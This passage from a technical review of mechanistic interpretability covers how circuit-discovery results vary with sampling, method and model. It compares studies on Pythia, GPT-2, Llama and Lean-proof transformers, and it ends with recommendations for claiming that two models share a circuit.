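Perfect accuracy shows that each subgraph can do the task by itself, but not that the intact model uses both. A search that can choose among a model's weights has enough freedom that it may assemble a route that contributes little when the model runs normally. Even so, the example is evidence that accuracy and the usual quality criteria do not pick out a unique circuit.

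### How circuits change with the sample

The sheaves show that different circuits can exist, but not how often a standard method will return a different one. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studies this by treating circuit discovery as estimation from a sample. An edge has an average effect over all the prompts in a task, and a researcher estimates that average from the few hundred or thousand prompts in a dataset.

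For example, suppose an edge's true average effect is 0.05, and its effect on single prompts has a standard deviation of 0.5 (invented values). With 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.5 / √100 = 0.05, so about one sample in six will give the edge a negative score. A method that keeps only edges with positive scores will then leave it out, so a small error in the score changes the circuit.

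Méloux, Portet and Peyrard resampled their datasets 100 times and repeated the whole search on each resample. They tested EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and the simpler variant that averages two gradients. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and Greater-Than, and the models were GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In other runs they paraphrased the prompts, changed the strength of the noise that served as a counterfactual, or combined the scores by median instead of mean.

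The circuits were unstable under nearly all of these changes. Gradient estimates caused only part of this instability. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the researchers measured the exact effect of every edge on every prompt. These effects varied widely between prompts, and EAP added further variation. When the researchers varied several settings at once on Greater-Than, no method consistently returned more similar circuits than the others.

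A larger sample removes some of this instability. With 10,000 prompts in the invented example, the standard error falls to 0.005 and the edge's sign is no longer in doubt. A larger sample does not help when the counterfactual changes, because that changes the task. The overlap between circuits also does not show whether they work differently, which requires a separate test.

### Different edges that do the same copying

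Bayat Makou and colleagues ran such a test on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the same five words again. The model should continue with the target. They built prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common in Pythia's training data, plus a control set drawn from all the bands. For each model and each of the five conditions, they ran ACDC on three sets of prompts, which gave 75 circuits.

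The table compares circuits from the same band with circuits from different bands, then shows how accurately the circuits copied words from their own band and from the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own band | Accuracy, other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
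| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Each circuit works almost as well on the other bands as on its own. But circuits from the same band share slightly more edges than circuits from different bands, and the difference is statistically reliable in every model. A researcher who compared only edges could therefore conclude that the models process rare and common words with different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization".

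Most of the variation is unrelated to word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same word-frequency band. Circuits from one set of prompts still performed about as well on another set from that band, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

#### The shared core

The circuits share a core, but its size depends on how strictly one defines it. Edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and 14% in the largest. Adding the edges that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The core includes many of the heads in the induction mechanism, which is the expected way to do this task.

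Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band, which they define as edges found in only one condition, help the other bands 81–97% as much as their own. But the accuracy gained by adding these edges to the strict core equals the gap between that core and the full circuit to two decimal places, so the calculation presumably covers every edge outside the core. If so, the figure is another measure of how well whole circuits transfer and does not isolate the edges unique to a band.

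How researchers run a circuit also affects whether they can detect such differences. ACDC had selected only some of the outgoing edges of each node in the strict core. Keeping all of them raised the core's accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Two circuits with the same heads but different connections could look identical when every outgoing edge is kept.

#### Swapping activations between bands

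Another test copies the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output then switched to the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked as well as swaps within one. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism because the swaps took place in the last quarter of each model's layers, where the stream may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms that write their answers in the same format would also pass this test.

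A control experiment gives better support. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, either copying a word from the prompt or recalling an answer memorised in training, depending on the prompt's first token. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts, but circuits for different rules were right only 58% of the time, where choosing at random between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The transfer test can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are as distinct as these.

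### One circuit that hides several mechanisms

The opposite mistake is to take one circuit as evidence of one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed how this can happen by mixing prompts from unrelated tasks, including addition and entity binding. In the entity-binding task, the model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what box D contains. The researchers used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

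| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The separate circuits for addition and entity binding hardly work on each other's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture of the two tasks works on both. Its edges show that it combines two mechanisms, though its faithfulness does not. Of those edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither.

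Nobody would mix these tasks by accident, so Rai and colleagues also looked for different mechanisms within a single task. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as IOI sentences with three people instead of two, and tested whether the circuit from one variant worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants across three models, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

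The 86 one-way results are hard to interpret because a circuit for a difficult variant may contain everything an easier variant needs, without the reverse being true. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in Pythia-1.4B. Circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored 72% on the rarer words. They attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger, not to a different mechanism.

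Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded the noise from the choice of test prompts. This threshold does not account for noise from the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found to be large. The seven pairs that failed in both directions, four from IOI and three from entity binding, are therefore the best evidence for different mechanisms within a task.

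#### Grouping prompts before the search

Data-driven Circuit Discovery sorts the prompts into groups that seem to use the same mechanism before running an ordinary search. Rai and colleagues tested one version of this method.

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately with a method such as EAP-IG.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's pattern of marks into 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the patterns differ most.
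4. Group prompts with similar numbers, using k-means clustering.
5. Find one circuit for each group with the usual method.

On a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits from these groups mostly worked only on their own task. When the researchers split the prompts at random, every circuit worked on both tasks.

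The method was less successful within tasks. It largely separated the variants in all 7 pairs that had failed to transfer in either direction, and in 4 of them the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random splits showed a boundary in 2 of the 7. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. The researchers also had to set the number of groups in these tests, because the automatic choice produced too many. The method works best where the mechanisms differ enough for a simple transfer test to reveal the difference, though it doesn't need labels assigning prompts to variants.

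### Circuits for single prompts

If prompts were grouped as finely as possible, each prompt would have its own circuit. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for such circuits among the model's own attention heads and MLP blocks, without the transcoders that attribution graphs require.

Standard methods do badly at finding circuits for single prompts. With 1,000 edges in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG circuits for single IOI prompts recovered less than 50% of the model's performance on average, while one circuit for the whole dataset recovered about 65%. The comparison slightly favours the shared circuit, because errors on different prompts can cancel in its average. On astronomy questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, EAP-IG did better than random selection only when the circuit included about a quarter of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Wu and Barez blame noisy gradients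 and interactions between edges. An edge can score highly on one prompt by accident, and averaging over many prompts would dilute that score.

They found that when EAP-IG failed on a prompt, the circuit it found for a paraphrase could succeed on the original. In that case the prompt had a small circuit, but EAP-IG missed it because of its scores. Their solution, best-of-N sampling, generates several candidate circuits and keeps the most faithful. On MMLU questions, circuits with 1.3% of the edges recovered about 60% of the model's performance on average.

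The usual faithfulness formula is unstable on single prompts, because it divides by the gap between the original and the counterfactual, which may be tiny. Wu and Barez use

NDF = 1 − min(|m(N) − m(C)| / |m(N) − m(∅)|, 1)

with the same symbols as in the faithfulness formula. On one marketing question, the full model scored −0.04, the circuit 0.10 and the model on the counterfactual −0.16. The usual formula gives about 2.2, which looks like a circuit that far outperforms the model. NDF gives 0, because the circuit's distance from the model, 0.14, is larger than the whole gap of 0.12.

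The uniqueness problem is worse for circuits found on a single prompt. Such a circuit has to match only one number, and many unrelated subgraphs might do that. Choosing the best of several candidates by the same number makes a chance match more likely. Testing the circuit on paraphrases not used in the search would give some protection.

### Noise, redundancy or different mechanisms

Two circuits for the same task can differ because the sample was small, because the model can do the same step in more than one way, or because it handles some prompts differently from others, and each explanation predicts a different result.

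| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Repeat the search on fresh prompts of the same kind, then on larger samples | Circuits differ even within one kind of prompt, and agree more as samples grow |
| Redundancy in the model | Remove the edges unique to each circuit from the full model, separately and then together | The behaviour survives each separate removal but not the joint one |
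| Different mechanisms | Run each circuit on the other's prompts, and remove each from the full model | Each circuit works only on its own prompts, and its removal harms mainly those |

Good transfer rules out very different mechanisms but cannot distinguish noise from redundancy. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge this about their own results and say that only removing several circuits from the model would give specific evidence of redundancy. Removing any one of their 75 circuits from the full model reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less, so no complete second route remained, which rules out the simplest form of redundancy. The circuits apparently share an indispensable part with interchangeable edges around it. The backup heads that cause self-repair would fit this description.

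### Whether it matters

Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that a unique explanation is unnecessary. On this view, if a researcher wants to predict or control a model, any explanation that lets them do so is good enough. Similarly, physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

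The copying experiments support this reply for some purposes. Someone who wants to predict whether a Pythia model will copy a word, or to stop it from copying, could use almost any of the 75 circuits. A replication on subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer between bands. But one search is not enough to establish which connections the model uses, because most edges in the largest model's circuits did not recur in all three. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the edges that most of them select. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Repeated searches with ACDC take a lot of compute, since finding the 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

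The reply also holds only if the circuits do the same computation, which high faithfulness on one dataset cannot establish. In Qwen2.5-7B, the entity-binding circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

Non-uniqueness is another reason not to score methods against a published circuit. If a researcher treated one of the two IOI sheaves as the correct answer, a method that returned the other would appear to have missed nearly everything.

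## Comparing circuits across models and tasks

Before comparing circuits from two different models, researchers have to decide which parts of one model correspond to which parts of the other, and that decision can determine whether the circuits look alike. Circuits found in the same model don't need this matching because, even when two searches return different edges for the same behaviour, those edges connect components of the same model.

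### Why two circuits cannot simply be overlaid

The numbering of attention heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping heads 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small, along with their weights, would leave every output unchanged. There is therefore no reason to expect a second training run from a different random start to put a name mover at 9.9.

Layers have a meaningful order, but models differ in depth and width. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and 1,188 in Qwen3-4B. A circuit with a tenth of the components would have about 24 in the first model and 119 in the second. Autoencoder features don't solve the problem because each model has its own feature dictionary, and *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out that two dictionaries have no built-in correspondence.

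A model's tokenizer can change the task. Llama-3.1 predicts the answer to 17 + 25 as a single token, but Qwen and Gemma first predict only the "4", so MIB excludes them from its arithmetic task.

Attention heads keep the same numbering across checkpoints from one training run and between a model and its fine-tuned versions, but what a head does can still change.

### Four levels of comparison

Researchers can compare circuits at four levels, from single connections to the whole procedure.

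| Level | What counts as a match | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | The same connection between the same two components | Shared numbering, or a rule for matching components |
| Heads | The same attention head | Shared numbering, or a rule for matching heads |
| Component roles | A component that does the same job, such as copying names | A test for each role that works in both models |
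| Algorithm | The same steps, feeding into each other in the same way | Tests for the roles, plus interventions on the links between them |

Comparing roles or algorithms avoids the numbering problem but takes more work, because researchers have to establish what each part does.

The usual measure of overlap in edges or heads is the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The two circuits below come from a small invented graph with an input, heads A and B, and an output.

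| Edge | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input → A | Yes | Yes |
| A → B | Yes | No |
| B → output | Yes | Yes |
| Input → B | No | Yes |
| A → output | No | Yes |

The circuits share two of the five edges, so their edge overlap is 2/5 = 0.4. Both contain heads A and B, so their head overlap is 1. But in circuit 1 head B uses A's output, while in circuit 2 the two heads run in parallel. Two circuits can therefore have a head overlap of 1 and still implement different algorithms.

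Numbering can also make similar circuits look different. Suppose another model has the same chain as circuit 1, but the head with the same function as A is labeled C. Only the edge from B to the output would match, so the overlap would be 1/5 = 0.2.

The index also depends on circuit size. A circuit of 100 edges that lies inside one of 1,000 edges scores 0.1. Two random circuits that each contain a proportion p of the model overlap by about p / (2 − p), which is 0.05 when p is 10% and 0.33 when p is 50%, so an overlap of 0.3 would be far above chance for the smaller circuits and slightly below it for the larger ones.

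### Circuits across training and scale

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of the Pythia models, each of which has 154 saved checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of text. They studied four tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, subject–verb agreement and choosing a gendered pronoun. For each task, they used EAP-IG at every checkpoint of the models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

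Individual attention heads changed function during training, while the model's performance stayed fairly stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9, which continued sequences such as days of the week, lost that function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues divided the IOI circuit into three steps. Induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, these steer the name movers, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads change the logits. (Copy-suppression heads lower the score of words that have already appeared.) For each step, they measured

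importance = effect of patching the expected heads / effect of patching every component that could affect that step

The results were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that change the logits. They stayed stable when individual heads changed roles and were also high in the larger models.

This is good evidence that the same roles persisted across checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues selected the heads again at each checkpoint by testing what they did, so the scores do not show that the same heads persisted. A score near 50% is also consistent with other mechanisms operating alongside the expected one.

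The same type of component can affect a task differently in different models. Unlike the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, Pythia's copy-suppression heads help the model by lowering the score of the wrong name. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar difference when they reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium. They found all the types of component that Wang and colleagues had described, but the one active negative head attended only to the repeated name and lowered its score.

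Larger Pythia models had circuits with more nodes. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task. Larger models also have more nodes in total, so this does not show that their circuits make up a larger share of the network.

The Pythia models share an architecture and training procedure, and Tigges and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to other model families or harder tasks. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) gives some reason for that caution, reporting that models of about a billion parameters with different architectures used different mechanisms for composed tasks. It suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead of trying to transfer a specific circuit between them.

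Models may also differ in how many mechanisms they use for a task. In all three models, Rai and colleagues found pairs of IOI variants where the circuit for each variant failed on the other. They found such pairs for entity binding only in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Components that several tasks share

Comparing two tasks in one model avoids the numbering problem. Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with Colored Objects, in which a prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. They used path patching on GPT-2 Medium and kept the top 2% of heads at each stage.

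Of the 32 heads that appear in either the IOI or the Colored Objects circuit, 25 (78%) appear in both. Both circuits detect a repeated word and use mover heads to copy the answer. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads' attention away from the wrong words, while in Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question's key words reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to the one-in-three chance of guessing the right colour. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

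The inhibition heads were also active in Colored Objects, but they suppressed all the colours about equally. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more like the one for IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the mover heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence than the overlap because it shows that the connection between inhibition and mover heads works the same way on different prompts. It does not show that the unmodified model uses that connection well for Colored Objects.

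Such reuse does not always occur. Merullo and colleagues note that the IOI and Greater-Than circuits found by hand in GPT-2 small share essentially no heads. Zhang and colleagues used spectral circuit analysis on twelve tasks in the same model and found that some units ranked highly in most tasks, some only within a family such as subject–verb agreement, and some in a single task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

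### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

Two tasks may share components because they share an algorithm, or because the model needs those components for everything. Li and Subramani tried to distinguish these explanations in five models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3-4B. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, MIB's multiple-choice test about colours, and the Easy and Challenge versions of ARC.

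1. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10%.
2. They put a unit in the task's consensus circuit if it appeared in at least half of those single-prompt circuits.
3. They measured reuse, the average share of a single-prompt circuit that the consensus circuit covers. If a prompt's circuit has 24 components and 21 are in the consensus circuit, reuse for that prompt is 87.5%.
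4. They set the consensus circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts from each task.

They did all this with both EAP-IG and RelP. They also used two kinds of unit: whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

For each task, the specificity gap is the accuracy lost by removing that task's circuit minus the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits. In an invented example, if removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points and removing the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. Unlike the net score, which compares one circuit's effects on several tasks, the gap compares several circuits' effects on one task. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model loses when the circuit is removed than when a random set of the same size is removed, divided by the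 model's normal accuracy.

| Units and method | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Li and Subramani found that component circuits were consistent from prompt to prompt but barely specific to their tasks, whereas neuron circuits were more task-specific but less consistent. The overall pattern also held when they replaced activations with means instead of zeros.

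#### The part played by MLP blocks

Many of the component circuits contained most of the model's MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 blocks, and a typical EAP-IG circuit for one prompt included 20 to 24. For addition in Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits included all 28. Removing so much of a model would damage almost any task, so a specificity gap near zero is unsurprising. The high reuse is also less informative when the method selects nearly every block each time.

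Li and Subramani say they matched the random control to the circuit's mix of heads and MLP blocks, but a circuit with all 28 MLP blocks leaves none for the control. The necessity scores for such circuits may therefore be too high.

Smaller circuits were sometimes more specific. With only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most of the models. In another test, using the top 10%, Li and Subramani separated the components that two tasks shared from those found in only one. Removing the components found only for addition reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. For the other tasks, removing the components found only for one task hurt accuracy on different tasks about as much as on that task, or more.

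The specificity gaps of RelP's component circuits also differed by model, at 13 to 14 points in the two Gemma models and between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the Llama and Qwen models. The choice of method could affect a circuit's contents more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

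These findings do not overturn those of Merullo and colleagues, who counted only attention heads and tested what the heads did. Li and Subramani found 17 components common to all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads sent most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attended to the relevant tokens in several of the tasks, such as the digits in addition and the names in IOI. A general-purpose head like this could take part in several algorithms.

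#### Why neurons recur so rarely

Prompts may share a mechanism even when they reuse few neurons. Li and Subramani repeated the tests on Gemma 2 2B with autoencoder features, which behaved much like neurons. On IOI, removing the 256 features shared by at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100%, while removing each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the correct name. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name differ between prompts. The model could still handle "Mary" and "Alice" in the same way using different units, and detecting that similarity would require comparing the units' roles rather than counting shared units.

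All these overlaps are between circuits in the same model. The experiments show that a broad pattern recurs across five models, but they don't show that the models share circuits for any of the six tasks.

### The Lean study

The scoring procedure can also produce a tidy result about shared circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) tested this on models that predict the next step of a short proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

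Four of the nine tasks use a single rule, such as proving "p and q" from proofs of p and q. The other five combine rules. For example, to prove "(p and q) or r" without a proof of r, the model has to choose the left side and then prove "p and q". Sheng and Fu randomised the names and added irrelevant premises but kept the rules fixed, so they knew how each task broke down into parts.

Sheng and Fu trained transformers with 8 layers of 128 heads, first on correct answers and then with reinforcement learning. One version was dense, and the others were trained with 25% to 90% of their weights held at zero. The main comparison is between the dense model and the one with 75% of its weights at zero. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds of graph from each: a compact circuit that preserves the predictions, a wider graph that includes surrounding connections, and a graph chosen to stay within a fixed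 loss. They then compared the ten highest-scoring entries.

| What they compared | Overlap | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, with ties broken by list order | 0.666 | – |
| Heads, with ties broken at random | 0.028 | – |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Heads, scored from individual weights | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The first three rows cover prompts that both models answered correctly. Connections are grouped by layer, by the types of component at each end, and by whether those components also belong to the circuits for simpler tasks.

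The large drop in head overlap comes from ties. Sheng and Fu scored each head by counting the selected connections that pass through it, and many heads had the same count. Suppose 60 heads tie for the top ten places. Taking the first ten on the list selects the same low-numbered heads in both models, even if the circuits are unrelated. Breaking ties at random removes this artificial agreement. The scores based on individual weights had no ties at the cut-off and gave an overlap close to chance.

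Low overlap between numbered heads does not show that the models use different algorithms, though, because the same role can fall to differently numbered heads in separately trained models. In one example that Sheng and Fu examined in detail, the two models followed similar steps using different components. Attention selected information from the prompt and wrote it to the residual stream, and later MLP components raised the score of the correct proof step. The low overlap between groups of connections is stronger evidence of a difference, because those groups do not depend on head numbers.

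High overlap can also be misleading. Two extractions from the same model had a structural overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but for the sparse model, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77.

#### Parts that appear only in the harder tasks

Sheng and Fu also compared circuits for combined proofs with those for the simpler proofs inside them. They call a node a bridge if it appears in the circuit for the combined task but in none of the circuits for the simpler tasks. Removing all the bridges from the sparse model lowered exact-match accuracy on the combined tasks from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, while accuracy on the simpler tasks stayed at 99.5% or higher. The bridges were therefore specific to the combined tasks, unlike most of the task-exclusive components in Li and Subramani's component circuits. Sheng and Fu used finer units, including single MLP neurons,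 which may explain the difference.

They also report that the models that gained most from reinforcement learning had the largest share of bridges. The evidence is thin, because only two training conditions had both large gains and many bridges. The one with the larger gain (31 points versus 25) had the smaller share of bridges (16% versus 34%).

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these comparisons involve small models. Tigges and colleagues found circuits in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and Li and Subramani studied models of up to 4 billion. Researchers have studied circuits in larger models, including CodeLlama-13B and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but only one model at a time, so these studies cannot show whether a circuit recurs in other models.

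*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) makes the largest direct comparison here. It matches features whose activations are correlated, then calculates the overlap of edges. It reports overlaps of 0.67 to 0.82 between Llama-7B and Llama-70B on three tasks, and 0.38 to 0.73 between model families. These overlaps are surprisingly high, given that repeated ACDC searches within Pythia-1.4B overlapped by only 0.385. The two comparisons use different units and methods, and matching features by their activations may also produce some of the agreement. The result needs replication with a random baseline before anyone relies on it.

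The tasks are also narrow. Most have one short correct answer, which makes it easy to construct a counterfactual and score the output. In open-ended writing, many continuations are acceptable, and a small change to the prompt may not produce a clear alternative.

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied how GPT-Neo-125M recites passages from its training data. They took 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model could continue word for word and shortened the prompts until it stopped reciting. They then looked for one circuit that starts recitation and another that continues it. The first circuit could also continue recitation, but the second could not start it. Circuits that prevented recitation also worked on code, emails and web pages, while those that caused it depended more on the type of text. The experiments measured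 the choice of the next token, not the quality of a long answer.

### What to fix before claiming a shared circuit

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which graph they extracted, the extraction rule and threshold, how they scored units and broke ties, the random baseline, how they represented queries and keys, the level of comparison, and any control tests. Comparing two models requires further decisions, preferably made before calculating the overlap.

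1. **The task.** Use prompts that both models answer well, and check that the answer requires the same prediction under both tokenizers.
2. **The search.** Use the same counterfactuals, metric, ablation and discovery method for both models. Otherwise a difference between EAP-IG and RelP could look like a difference between models.
3. **The size.** Choose circuits by the same rule, such as a fixed share of edges or a fixed level of faithfulness, and report their sizes under both.
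4. **The matching rule.** Say how a component in one model corresponds to a component in the other. For a claim about roles, use the same behavioural tests and cut-offs in both.
5. **The baselines.** Compare the overlap with that of random circuits of the same sizes and with that of repeated searches inside each model. Two models can hardly be expected to agree more closely than one model agrees with itself.
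6. **The intervention.** Change the same role in both models and check that the effects match. For IOI, a researcher could invert the position signal from the S-inhibition heads in each model, then measure whether the name movers turn towards the wrong name in both.
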